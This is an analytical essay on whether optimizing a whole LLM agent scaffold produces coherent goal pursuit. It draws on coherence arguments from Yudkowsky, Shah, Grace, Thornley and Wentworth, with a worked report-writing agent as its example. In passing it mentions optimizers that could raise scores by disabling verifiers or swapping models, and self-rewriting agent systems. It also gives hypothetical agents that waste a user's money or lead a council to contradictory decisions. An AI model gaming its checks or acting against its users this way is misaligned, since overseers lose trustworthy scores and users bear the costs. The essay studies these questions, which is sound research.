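# Does optimizing a whole agent scaffold produce coherent goal pursuit?

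## Agent scaffolds and the ways they are optimized

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as fixing a bug in a code base or researching a question and writing up the answer. Ordinary software around the model prepares its instructions, runs the searches and commands it writes, stores the results and ends the run. Developers at first wrote and tuned this software by hand, and most still do. But other programs now do a growing share of the tuning by rewriting the instructions or the software, or by retraining the model on the outcomes of whole runs. This matters to a long-standing debate about goal-directed machines because, according to coherence arguments, strong, general optimization removes self-defeating behaviour and so leaves a system that pursues its goals consistently.

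### From a model call to an agent

In a *model call*, a program sends the model some text, the prompt, and the model extends it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time until the answer is complete. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes the model as a function f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a, that keeps nothing between calls. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. The second call therefore has no trace of the first unless a program copies the first answer into the second prompt. Chatbots do this without showing the user, which is why they seem to remember a conversation.

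*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) says that an agent needs at least two things that a bare model lacks: memory to carry information across calls, and tools to act on the world. The simplest agent is then a loop in which a program sends the model a prompt, carries out the action that the answer specifies, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again.

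The *scaffold* is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory and control code. Many 2026 papers call it the "harness" instead. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, traces that word's popularity to February 2026 and the slogan "Agent = Model + Harness". Some writers use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the run and "harness" for what executes it. But running agents constantly reassemble their own prompts and tool lists, as Gertler and colleagues point out, so a reader can treat the two words as synonyms. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, with the same four parts. The pair is a *composite system*.

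The choice of scaffold can change results a great deal. In one comparison collected by Gertler and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, with a scaffold written for that benchmark and 6.7% with a general-purpose one. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks with one coding scaffold and six with another, but the sample was small and the comparison did not control for computing effort.

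### A report-writing agent and one of its runs

A hypothetical agent answers a question with a short report that cites its sources. It has four *modules*: a planner, a searcher, a writer and a checker. A module is one model call with a defined role in the scaffold. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) describes a module as a prompt, a set of weights, and a format for inputs and outputs. The four modules in this example share the same weights and a notes file, and differ only in their prompts and formats. The *control flow* is the code that decides which module runs next and when the run stops. It calls the planner, searcher, writer and checker in that order, and returns to the planner if the checker rejects the draft. A stop rule ends the run when the checker accepts the draft or after twenty model calls, whichever comes first.

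Suppose a user asks whether speed cameras reduce deaths on rural roads. The control code inserts the question into the planner's prompt, and the planner returns three search queries: one on deaths before and after installation, one on whether drivers slow down only near the camera, and one on whether cameras were installed just after an unusually bad year. For each query, the code calls a search engine and passes the resulting pages to the searcher, which copies out useful passages with their URLs. The code appends these to the notes file. The writer then receives the question and the notes and returns a draft.

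The checker compares the draft with the notes and rejects it because a sentence about drivers braking near cameras has no source. The planner runs again with the objection in its prompt and issues one more query. The searcher finds a study, the writer revises the draft, and the checker accepts it. The whole run takes ten model calls. A *rollout* is one complete run like this on one task, from the question to the final report.

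No single call received all the information from the run. The writer did not receive the search results that the searcher left out, and the planner received the objection but not the first draft. Van Duijn and colleagues say it is debatable whether the model or the surrounding code does the reflecting when a system has a model criticize its own earlier output. The same question applies to the agent's goal. If the report-writing agent pursues a goal, that pursuit is a property of the composite system, and reading the planner's prompt will not establish whether it exists.

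Real systems look much like this. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes one at the company Zeta Alpha in which an orchestrator issues search tasks, several readers extract evidence in parallel, an aggregator merges the evidence into mini-reports, and a writer produces the final text. The orchestrator stops when it judges the material sufficient or when the run reaches a fixed compute limit. This system has no separate checker, but the one in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) does. Its checker combines ordinary code, which requires every URL in the final output to match a page the agent opened, with a model call that scores the work against a rubric and returns "accept" or "reject".

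### Editing by hand and by machine

To improve an agent, a developer reads the records of failed runs, looks for a recurring failure and edits whatever seems responsible. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes this as current practice, with edits scattered across prompts, tools and control code. In the report-writing agent, the developer might notice figures without dates, add a line about dates to the writer's prompt, rerun five questions and keep the line if the reports look better. A developer who knows what the reports are for can also reject a change that raises scores for a bad reason. But few people have the patience to compare sixty versions this way.

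An *optimizer* is a procedure that changes a composite system to raise its score. It chooses between candidate versions by testing them on a set of tasks, the *search set*. When it compares many versions, say sixty, some will do well on those tasks by luck, so the winner should be measured on other tasks that played no part in the choice, the *held-out set*. Câmara and colleagues, for example, had 109 questions and kept 50 of them for the final test. Lin and colleagues ran their search on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, and reported their headline gain, from 69.7% to 77.0%, on the same 89 tasks. On a different benchmark, of software repairs, the finished scaffold scored 75.6%, against 75.2% for the original. A different benchmark is a harder test than new command-line tasks would have been, but the smaller gain shows why improvements on the search set need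 to be checked on other tasks.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write the aim of a search over scaffolds as

H* = arg max<sub>H</sub> E[r(τ, x)],

where x is a task, τ is the rollout that scaffold H produces around a fixed model, and r is the score of that rollout. In words: find the scaffold whose rollouts score highest on average. Training the model instead keeps the average and maximizes it over the weights, with the scaffold fixed.

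A single neural network can be trained with gradients, which give the direction in which to change each weight. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, explains that this method does not carry over to scaffolds because search engines, text files and if-statements have no gradients. Optimizers of scaffolds therefore work largely by trial and error, and each trial requires rollouts of the whole agent.

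The mildest of the three kinds of optimization changes only the prompts. For example, a model proposes a new wording for the checker's instructions. The whole agent then writes reports on the search set with that wording, and the optimizer keeps the wording if the reports score higher. Chen reduces the method to this cycle of proposing, scoring and keeping the best. The agent still plans, searches, writes and checks in the order its developer set.

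Rewriting the code can also change that order. The *proposer*, the model or agent that suggests the edits, could delete the checker, add a second notes file or let the writer request a search directly. In Lee and colleagues' system, the proposer is a coding agent with access to the code, scores and full run records of every earlier candidate. A typical search evaluates about 60 candidates over 20 rounds. The *executor*, the model that does the task inside the scaffold, does not change.

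Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights while the scaffold stays fixed. The agent writes several reports on the speed-camera question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the model outputs in the higher-scoring runs more probable. Since the four modules share one set of weights, an update that improves the writer also changes the planner, which may get better or worse. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) names two report-writing systems, Step-DeepResearch and AgentCPM-Report, whose developers trained the model for its specific agent framework. Ren and colleagues regard weight changes as slower, more lasting and harder to undo than scaffold changes.

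Câmara and colleagues compared automatically optimized prompts with expert-written ones on the same agent. With one-line prompts, the agent scored 0.513 out of 1 on the 50 held-out questions. With prompts that experts at the company had refined for more than a year, it scored 0.667. The best optimizer they tried started from the one-line prompts, could spend at most $50 per round, and reached 0.705. Its lead over the experts may be noise, because a language model did the grading and nobody ran a significance test. The rise from 0.513 is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how the agent's four prompts work together.

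### Parts that work against each other

An agent loop written by hand, one patch at a time, can easily contain rules that are sensible individually but conflict with each other. For example, the planner's prompt might require searching every side of a question while the stop rule allows only twenty calls, so a run on a broad question ends with half the plan unsearched. Similarly, if the checker rejects any sentence without a source, the writer can satisfy it by deleting the sentence. The planner then finds a gap in the report and orders the same search again, so the agent uses calls to repeat work it has just undone.

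The research literature has many milder cases. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, notes that compressing an agent's records more heavily saves money but can weaken later verification because it removes evidence. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) removed scaffold modules one at a time and concluded that a module helps when its intermediate checks match the benchmark's condition for accepting an answer. A module that checks for citations may not improve the score if the benchmark grades only factual accuracy.

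*SHarP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divided OpenHands, a widely used agent scaffold, into 27 removable instructions, tools and mechanisms, and tested removing many of them at once. OpenHands solved 29.44% of a set of general question-answering tasks with all 27 parts, 35.00% with 24 removed, and 14.44% with all of them removed. The 35.00% probably overstates the benefit of pruning, because it is the best result from several pruned versions tested on the same tasks. Another scaffold in the study did best with nothing removed. Still, most of the 27 parts in OpenHands had no measurable benefit on these tasks, and some may have hurt performance.

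There is a decent reason to expect that optimizing the whole scaffold will resolve conflicts between its parts, such as the checker and the planner. An optimizer that scores the final report doesn't reward the checker's strictness or the planner's thoroughness for its own sake, and an edit that resolves a conflict between them raises the score wherever in the scaffold it is made. Tuning each part separately can miss such edits. In *Learning from Research* (2026), swapping the best-scoring skills component for one that did slightly worse on its own (73.7% against 75.4%) raised the combined agent's score from 80.7% to 84.8%. With 57 tasks, that gain amounts to two or three tasks, but the argument for optimizing the whole scaffold hardly depends on it.

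The evidence from scaffolds that machines have already optimized is less clear. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports on a scaffold evolved for a small model. Removing its lessons file lowered the held-out score by 0.076, while removing its exit gate, its mid-run checkpoint or its hard blocks left the score on development tasks within noise. The search had apparently accumulated parts that did nothing, as developers also do. Useless parts don't necessarily conflict, but Lin and colleagues blame interference among the parts of their optimized scaffold for its result on the 30 hardest tasks, where it fell about one task short of Codex, a scaffold that people designed. Adding only the optimized scaffold's long-term memory to the starting scaffold beat Codex on those tasks, and therefore also beat the full optimized scaffold, which is stronger evidence of interference than the small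 shortfall.

A higher score after end-to-end optimization doesn't show whether a scaffold has become more coherent. Optimization of this kind changes the parts according to the final result. It might remove the conflicts between them and leave a system that pursues one goal, meaning that it makes one kind of outcome more likely across varied situations and changes course when something blocks it. But it could also raise the score by improving only the parts that had lowered it on the search set, leaving the rest unchanged.

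To decide between them for a particular agent, it is best to start with the coherence arguments and the kind of selection they require. The next step is to list what the optimizer could change, since further rounds won't remove a conflict in a part it can't change. The third is to examine how the optimizer proposes and accepts changes, and how strongly it can select with the rollouts available. The fourth is to check what the score rewards, because a report-writing agent can gain points without getting better at writing reports. The last is to test the finished system. For example, one could take away the agent's search engine halfway through a run, leave it a library catalogue, and see whether the planner, the writer and the checker still converge on a sourced answer.

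## What coherence arguments assume about selection

An agent is *coherent* if its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes, so that no sequence of them leaves it worse off by that ranking. The premise of *coherence arguments* is that inconsistent choices can leave an agent worse off, and the conclusion is that strongly optimized agents will look like expected-utility maximizers. An expected-utility maximizer gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the argument to machines in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry on Arbital, a website of technical explanations.

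### Paying to go in a circle

Yudkowsky's example is a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, another $50 to go on to San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley. Each ride looks like an improvement, but the traveller ends up back in Berkeley with $150 less, and may well set off again. Staying in Berkeley *dominates* the round trip, because it is better in one respect (money) and worse in none. This verdict requires only a steady preference for more money over less, not a consistent ranking of the three cities.

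Preferences can also conflict in how they treat probabilities. Arbital illustrates this with a simplified version of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0, the utility of $1 million be u₁, and the utility of $5 million be u₅. The first preference requires u₁ > 0.9u₅. The second requires 0.09u₅ > 0.1u₁, which means u₁ < 0.9u₅. No values of u₁ and u₅ satisfy both.

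A person with both preferences can lose money on them. Suppose two ten-sided dice decide the result, and a switch selects either the 10% gamble or the 9% one. The person pays a penny to move the switch to the 9% gamble. If the first die comes up anything but 9, the person wins nothing whichever way the switch points. If it comes up 9, the choice is now between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million, so the person pays another penny to move the switch back, and has spent two cents to leave it where it started.

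According to Yudkowsky, optimization that is strong enough and general enough should remove such behaviour wherever an alternative that dominates it takes little computation to find. The optimizer needs no theory of rationality to do this. A programmer who sees the taxi bill will fix the program, and reinforcement learning will make the round trip less probable if it gets less reward than staying put. Perfect rationality would take more computation than any real agent has, so Yudkowsky expects only that people won't be able to predict a large, specific inconsistency in a highly optimized agent. If they could foresee one with little computation, the agent or its optimizer could have removed it with little computation too.

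### Gaps that Yudkowsky concedes

The most important concession for scaffolds is that an advanced agent could keep one kind of incoherence if the selection pressure that produced it was sure to leave that incoherence alone. The agent's own internal optimization would also have to leave it in place, because otherwise the agent would modify itself to remove it.

Arbital also allows for inconsistencies that never harm the agent. Removing one of these isn't worth even a little computing power, and people might be able to predict it without being able to exploit it. Even if people can't predict any particular inconsistency, it doesn't necessarily follow that they can treat the agent as coherent. Yudkowsky knew of no relevant case where this inference fails, but he presented it as an assumption.

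Finally, a system could be powerful without having gone through much optimization. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015) treats the claim in its title as a separate premise, which would hold if either every practical way of building a powerful agent involves strong, general optimization or a powerful agent would apply such optimization to itself. Its example of an exception is a system that gets its power from running known algorithms on a great deal of hardware, and that somebody has stopped from modifying itself or building other agents.

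Language-model agents come close to this exception. The composite system is capable because its model was heavily optimized in training. The scaffold may have been optimized far less, through a choice among sixty candidate versions or an afternoon of a developer's edits. Its planner and checker can each be competent because the model is competent, even if nobody has optimized how they work together. The capability of a composite system is therefore weak evidence that its modules are consistent with one another.

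### Whether every behaviour is already coherent

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the usual next inference, that a coherent agent pursues goals. Any agent maximizes some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does after each possible history of the world and 0 to everything else. A robot that twitches on the floor maximizes a function of this kind. So does the taxi traveller, if it values a $150 tour of the Bay Area. Since the requirement to maximize some utility function rules out no behaviour, it can't by itself imply goal pursuit. Shah didn't deny that people may build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

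The objection depends on what counts as an outcome. The round trip is a loss if outcomes are snapshots of the world, such as being in Berkeley with a certain bank balance, but it may be exactly what the agent wanted if outcomes are whole histories. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, notes that an airline hasn't tricked a customer who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

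Katja Grace nevertheless thinks Shah's argument proves less than people take it to prove. Coherence can matter without making any behaviour impossible, because it can make some behaviours more probable than others. She also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalize its behaviour, since coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. She gives the example of two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the couple in conflict will probably settle the matter and drive off.

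She also gives the example of a software assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 for a membership with classes they can't attend, which is worse than the $5 one. Some utility function fits these choices. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and just weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

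When such an agent does change, Grace expects it to stay much the same but become more consistent. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about some exact sequence of trades. She also expects it to waste less, and so push harder towards the outcomes it already favoured. She offers these as plausible hypotheses and says that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, since humans still give inconsistent answers to the Allais problem.

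Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, commented on Grace's essay that nobody has explained what these inner preferences are. Grace suggests in a footnote that something inside an agent might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a character in a game. People can prove theorems about health points, and health points have some connection to real health, but they don't help anyone design an artificial liver.

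This reply seriously weakens claims about what goes on inside a single neural network. It weakens claims about a scaffold less, because some of a scaffold's conflicting parts are text files. Anyone can read the prompts that tell the planner to find more sources and the checker to remove weak ones, and can see in the run records that each module undoes the other's work. Identifying this conflict doesn't require a theory of what the agent wants, though the preferences of the agent as a whole (if it has any) remain as obscure as Ngo says.

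### Pressure on the process that makes the agent

A coherence argument doesn't change an agent merely by being correct. Grace describes three routes by which the incentives behind it could do so:

- the agent may have reason to reform its own preferences;
- the process that produces the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may favour more coherent versions;
- coherent agents may have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

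She argues mainly about self-reform, and says she expects the other two routes to be similar but hasn't thought them through. But for an optimized scaffold, the route that matters is the process that produces the agent, because the report-writing agent has no rivals during a task, and only its optimizer can rewrite its prompts or control code between runs.

An agent that reforms itself measures losses by its own preferences, but an optimizer that reforms an agent measures them by a drop in score, and the two measures can differ. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI system then buys one for $15, because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system is perfectly coherent by its own ranking, yet the owner has a reason to change it. Conversely, if two modules defeat each other's purposes without lowering the score, the score provides no incentive to change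 either of them.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (Grace, AI Impacts, 2021) lists four conditions for the incentive toward coherence to change an agent that nobody else is editing. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make fixing it a priority. The prospect of that loss must also motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its preferences. The page adds that similar conditions might apply to an outside party with power over the agent, such as its developers, but that it is less clear whether coherence gives them any motive beyond wanting the agent's preferences to match their own. A scaffold optimizer seems to add no separate pressure toward coherence, because it selects for score and favors coherence only where coherence raises the score.

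*Agency and Coherence*, a short and openly speculative post, describes how selection could produce coherence without anyone intending it. It starts with a population of simple replicators whose random reflexes turn one situation into another. Some go in circles, turning A into B, B into C and C back into A. Those that never double back reach a given situation more reliably, so selection favours them if that situation helps them reproduce. Once coherent replicators are common, they can exploit the incoherent ones, which strengthens the pressure. The post notes that machine-learning models mostly train alone and so face a weaker version of this pressure. The same is true of a scaffold in a search. Nobody is trying to exploit its inconsistencies, so they count against it only when its tasks happen to expose them.

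Avoiding incoherence can also slow an agent down. A commenter on the post compares an agent that never makes an incoherent move and takes one unit of time per step with an agent that errs on 1% of steps but takes 0.99 units. The commenter calculates that the faster agent does better on tasks of up to 68 steps. The figure apparently comes from 0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.505, which means the faster agent still has a better than even chance of having made no error by then. Treating one error as fatal is harsh, but the comparison matters for agents with short runs. At the same error rate, a twenty-call run has an 82% chance of containing no errors, so checking every call could easily take more time than it saves.

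### Whether the theorems exist

Yudkowsky wrote that a large family of theorems lies behind the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of them proves what the argument requires, which is that an agent either acts as an expected-utility maximizer or is liable to choose dominated strategies. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent can rank its options completely and consistently.

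Thornley's main target is the axiom of *completeness*, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose somebody can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the choice. For many people it wouldn't, so they have a gap in their preferences. The standard way to exploit a gap is to offer two swaps. A person who holds the egg and a dollar may trade both for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

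But the person's preferences don't require the second swap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. An agent that follows this policy can't lose money in this way. The policy also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance which swaps are coming. The agent's preferences still have gaps, so no utility function represents them.

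In the comments, a critic offered a short proof that if nobody can pump money from an agent, its preferences can't be circular, and called this a coherence theorem. Thornley accepted the proof but not the label, because an agent can avoid circular preferences without maximizing expected utility. They eventually agreed that completeness is an extra assumption, but disagreed about how misleading earlier writers had been. The taxi example still holds, since its preferences are circular. Thornley's argument casts doubt on the step from showing no visible waste to having one consistent ranking of everything.

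The same step is doubtful for scaffolds. Thornley's policy requires a record of what the agent has turned down, and an optimizer can easily add one. For example, the control code could log every source the checker deletes and stop the planner from restoring those sources. The modules would no longer undo each other's work, but their preferences about sources would still differ.

### What selection has to produce

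*Selection Theorems*, a research programme by the mathematician John Wentworth, studies what kinds of agent a given environment or training process will favour, rather than what a rational agent must be like. The selection needn't be biological. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to Wentworth's work, includes cases where a researcher scraps some agent designs and keeps others.

Wentworth's account weakens the standard conclusion of coherence theorems for agents with memory. An agent with internal state can avoid dominated strategies without having a single utility function, as long as it is Pareto-optimal over several, meaning that no other strategy would do better by one of them without doing worse by another. A composite system could therefore pursue conflicting goals, like a committee whose members want different things, without wasting resources. Wentworth also notes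 that these results show only that some better strategy exists, and that whether selection finds it depends on everything else being equal.

More recent theorems connect performance to internal structure directly. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reduces prediction to bets between two options whose chances of success add up to 1. Let m be the distance of either chance from ½, and w the probability that the agent picks the worse option. Its regret δ, the share of the best achievable success rate that it gives up, is then

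δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

Low regret requires an agent to reliably pick the better of two options only when their success rates differ substantially. If the options succeed 90% and 10% of the time, an agent with a regret of 5% can pick the worse one only about 5.6% of the time. If they succeed 51% and 49% of the time, an agent that always picks the worse one has a regret of 3.9%.

From this, Nayebi derives what agents must represent to do well on average over a set of tests. Long-horizon tests require an accurate model of how actions change the world, but purely short-sighted ones don't. Tests that fall into separate blocks favour an internal state divided the same way. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its tasks never test. These results concern what an agent predicts rather than what it pursues, so they don't show that selection produces consistent goals.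 They do support a general expectation that selection shapes an agent only in the ways its tasks test.

The behavioral selection model departs further from Yudkowsky's picture. In this model, selection acts on behaviour, and whichever motives produced the favoured behaviour survive. The result could be one consistent goal or a collection of habits that happened to score well together. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* defends a closely related view, that intelligent systems carry out computations that correlated with high performance in the past rather than maximizing a single fixed utility function. Its main evidence is that mammals value play, friendship and safety for their own sake, although evolution selected these values because they helped animals survive and reproduce.

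The post presents this as low-confidence speculation, and one could object to its evidence from mammals that evolution has had little time to act on modern human behaviour. But it is the natural starting assumption for a scaffold. The scaffold's optimizer keeps edits that raised the score on particular tasks, so the finished scaffold may contain one rule that helped with medical questions and another that helped with legal ones, with nothing relating the two. One commenter takes a middle position, that agents will tend to resolve the conflicts that obstruct what they currently care about without becoming global utility maximizers. This seems reasonable to me as a general prediction for agents of any kind.

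### A checklist for an optimized agent

These texts suggest six conditions under which optimization should remove a particular inconsistency from a composite system. The list is a reconstruction, since none of the texts presents it in this form.

1. The score depends on what the whole agent achieves, with no separate scores for its modules.
2. The optimizer can change the parts that conflict.
3. Selection is strong enough to detect the loss. The difference between the version with the conflict and the version without it has to stand out from the luck of individual runs.
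4. The tasks are varied. They must bring the conflict out, and there must be enough different ones that a patch for a single question can't win.
5. The inconsistency lowers the score within one scored episode, the stretch of work that receives a single score. For most scaffold optimizers this is one rollout.
6. Removing the inconsistency is cheap, both in finding the edit and in running the edited agent.

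The conditions on strength, variety and low computation come from Yudkowsky's claim about strong, general optimization and alternatives that take little computation. Nayebi's results are another reason to require variety. The conditions on detecting the loss and being able to change the parts come from the AI Impacts list, adapted to an outside optimizer. Scoring the whole agent by its results provides the reason for outcomes to matter that Shah found missing. The condition about a single episode removes the exception Yudkowsky left for pressures that miss one kind of incoherence.

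The checklist applies to one inconsistency at a time. The same search may meet all six conditions for an inconsistency between the planner and the checker but fail several for one that arises only on rare questions. If a condition fails, something else, such as a lucky edit or a better model, may still remove the inconsistency, but the coherence argument gives no reason to expect this.

### A loop that adds and deletes sources

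Suppose the report-writing agent's planner can add sources to the notes file directly, and its checker can delete any that it considers weak. On the speed-camera question, the planner is prompted to include a range of viewpoints, so it adds two newspaper articles. The checker is prompted to look for published research, so it deletes them. The planner finds the viewpoints missing and adds the articles again. Each cycle costs $0.12 in model calls, and a limit in the control code ends the exchange after five cycles. The agent has then spent $0.60, but the notes file is unchanged and the writer produces the same report that it would have produced anyway. As in the taxi example, the money is spent on returning to the starting point, but here the loop involves two modules instead of one confused traveller.

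Suppose the report earns 0.80 out of 1 for quality. If the score measures only quality, the agent gets 0.80 with or without the loop, so nothing selects against the loop. An optimizer that accepts only strict improvements would even reject an edit that did nothing but remove it. But if the wasted cycles used up calls that the agent needed for searching, the report would be worse and its score would fall.

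Now suppose the developer subtracts 0.1 for every dollar spent:

score = quality − 0.1 × cost in dollars.

At a penalty of 0.1 per dollar, the loop's $0.60 lowers the score by 0.06, or 6 points on a 100-point scale, regardless of the run's other costs. An edit that removes the loop now has an advantage, though whether a search would detect a 6-point difference depends on how noisy the scores are and how many rollouts it can run. The advantage scales with the penalty the developer sets, so at 0.01 per dollar it would be 0.6 points.

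Several edits would recover most or all of the loss, but only some would settle the disagreement. The optimizer could rewrite the two prompts to agree on what counts as a good source. It could also cut the limit from five cycles to one, which would reduce the loss from 6 points to 1.2 without changing either prompt. Deleting the checker would recover all 6 points if the reports stayed as good without it. The optimizer favours whichever edit gains the most points, so a large drop in wasted money isn't evidence that the modules now share a standard.

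### An inconsistency between two tasks

Penalizing spending does not prevent inconsistencies that cost money only after the agent has finished. Suppose a town council that has speed cameras asks the agent whether to replace them with speed humps. The agent relies on insurance claims and recommends humps, so the council pays $50,000 for the change. A year later, the council asks whether to go back to cameras. The evidence is the same, but this time the agent relies on police records and recommends cameras, so the council pays another $50,000. It has now spent $100,000 and has the cameras it started with.

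Each report cites its sources correctly and argues well, so a grader who reads one report at a time gives each of them 0.80. The grader would have given the same score to an equally careful report that recommended the opposite. All four possible pairs of recommendations therefore average 0.80, though only two of them would keep the council on one course. The agent can get the best possible score on both tasks and still lead the council back to where it started.

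Neither a longer search nor a thousand more questions would help, because each report would still be scored separately. An answer key would help with questions that have a settled answer, since one of two contradictory reports would lose points. For the rest, the developer would have to score reports together, for example by having the grader read two reports and take off points if no council could sensibly follow both.

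## Which parts the optimizer can change

It is usually easy to find out whether an optimizer can edit the conflicting parts, because someone had to specify what it may change. Lee and colleagues, for instance, give their proposer written instructions on which files it may modify.

### Listing the parts

It helps to list the parts of the composite system and note whether the optimizer, a person working by hand, or nobody changes each one. Most of these parts belong to the agent itself. *Harness Engineering* divides coding agents into seven subsystems. It places stopping conditions in the agent loop and permissions in a separate subsystem, so an optimizer may have access to one but not the other. The list also includes two parts outside the agent, the scorer and the optimizer's own procedure for proposing and accepting edits. Changing either can alter what the search selects for.

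Suppose the developer lets an optimizer rewrite three of the report-writing agent's prompts, its search tool and the layout of its notes file. The developer revises a few other parts by hand between the optimizer's searches and leaves the rest alone.

| Part | In the report-writing agent | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One model, shared by all four modules | Nobody |
| Prompts | Planner, searcher and writer | Optimizer |
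| Prompts | Checker | Developer |
| Tool code | Calls the search engine and trims the pages | Optimizer |
| Memory | Layout of the notes file | Optimizer |
| Control flow | Plan, search, write, check; back to the planner after a rejection | Developer |
| Stopping rule | An accepted draft or twenty model calls | Nobody |
| Permissions | May search and read pages, but not log in or pay | Nobody |
| Scorer | A model that grades finished reports against a rubric | Developer |
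| Optimizer's procedure | Try an edit, keep it if the search-set score rises | Nobody |

The memory row covers only the layout of the notes file, because the agent itself changes the contents in every run. This agent starts each question with an empty file, but other agents keep what they write. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes long-term memories that grow as the agent solves tasks. Such an agent keeps changing after the search ends, possibly without anyone testing the result.

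Published descriptions often leave out the parts in the fixed rows. *EvoAgent* (2026) omits the sandbox, orchestration and serving layers from its list of components because its optimization loop never modifies them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) sorts methods for improving a single agent by whether they target the model's behaviour, its prompts, its memory or its tools, which leaves no category for stopping rules or permissions. Developers also move parts between rows. *Harness Engineering* compared eight coding agents with their source code from three months earlier and found that developers had been moving rules about behaviour from prompts into configuration, where a prompt optimizer can't change them.

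Lin and colleagues give an unusually complete list of what their optimizer can change. It can edit the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, skills, sub-agent settings, long-term memory and middleware, which is code that manages context, execution and recovery. The verifier, run records, tracing code and model settings are read-only, and the optimizer may not delete the original prompt. These limits stop it from raising the score by disabling the verifier, swapping the model or giving the model a larger reasoning budget.

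Even if every relevant part can be changed, a single optimizer may not be able to change them all. *EvoAgentX* (2025) uses separate optimizers for prompts, the order of the steps, and memory. All three receive feedback from evaluations, so any of them might resolve a conflict by changing the part it controls, but none can edit both a prompt and the order of the steps.

In some systems the scorer or the optimizer's procedure changes too. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) changes a model's weights and its scaffold together, and also studies repairs to the evaluation code. A repair can make the scorer more accurate, but scores from before and after it are not directly comparable. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model proposes edits while running inside the scaffold it is editing, so an accepted edit can also change how the model makes its next proposal. *Harness^2* (Xu, Chen and colleagues,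 2026) starts every task from the same scaffold and edits it for that task alone. A library of earlier scaffolds and lessons carries over between tasks and guides later edits, so the lasting change is in the optimizer.

*Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by letting agents rewrite the procedure that produces their successors. In one variant, the newest agent also chooses which earlier agents to modify next. It learned to concentrate on promising ones, while a human-written rule consistently produced high scorers. According to *Beneath the Surface* (2026), the evaluator stays fixed in this system. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) builds on the same system but also fixes the rule for choosing which agents to modify, so that it can compare methods fairly. Readers therefore can't tell from a method's name alone which parts the optimizer could change in a particular experiment.

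### How a fixed part preserves a conflict

On the speed-camera question, the report-writing agent began with three queries, so the checker read the first draft at the sixth model call. Each revision with one new query takes four more calls, one each by the planner, searcher, writer and checker. If the checker keeps rejecting drafts, the rejections come at calls 6, 10, 14 and 18. The planner then orders another search at call 19, as if there will always be another round. The searcher copies out a passage at call 20, but the stopping rule ends the run before the writer can use it.

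A call limit is compatible with coherence, since a planner could plan within it. But this optimizer can't change the limit, and it can't directly give the planner the number of calls remaining, because the control code would have to insert that number into the prompt. It could make the planner less likely to search again, but the planner would then skip useful searches in runs with calls to spare. It could also happen to find a prompt that makes the planner open with five queries. The checker would then read drafts at calls 8, 12, 16 and 20, and runs of this kind would waste no calls. The score might rise, but the planner would still not account for the limit, and one revision with two queries would make the timing wrong again.

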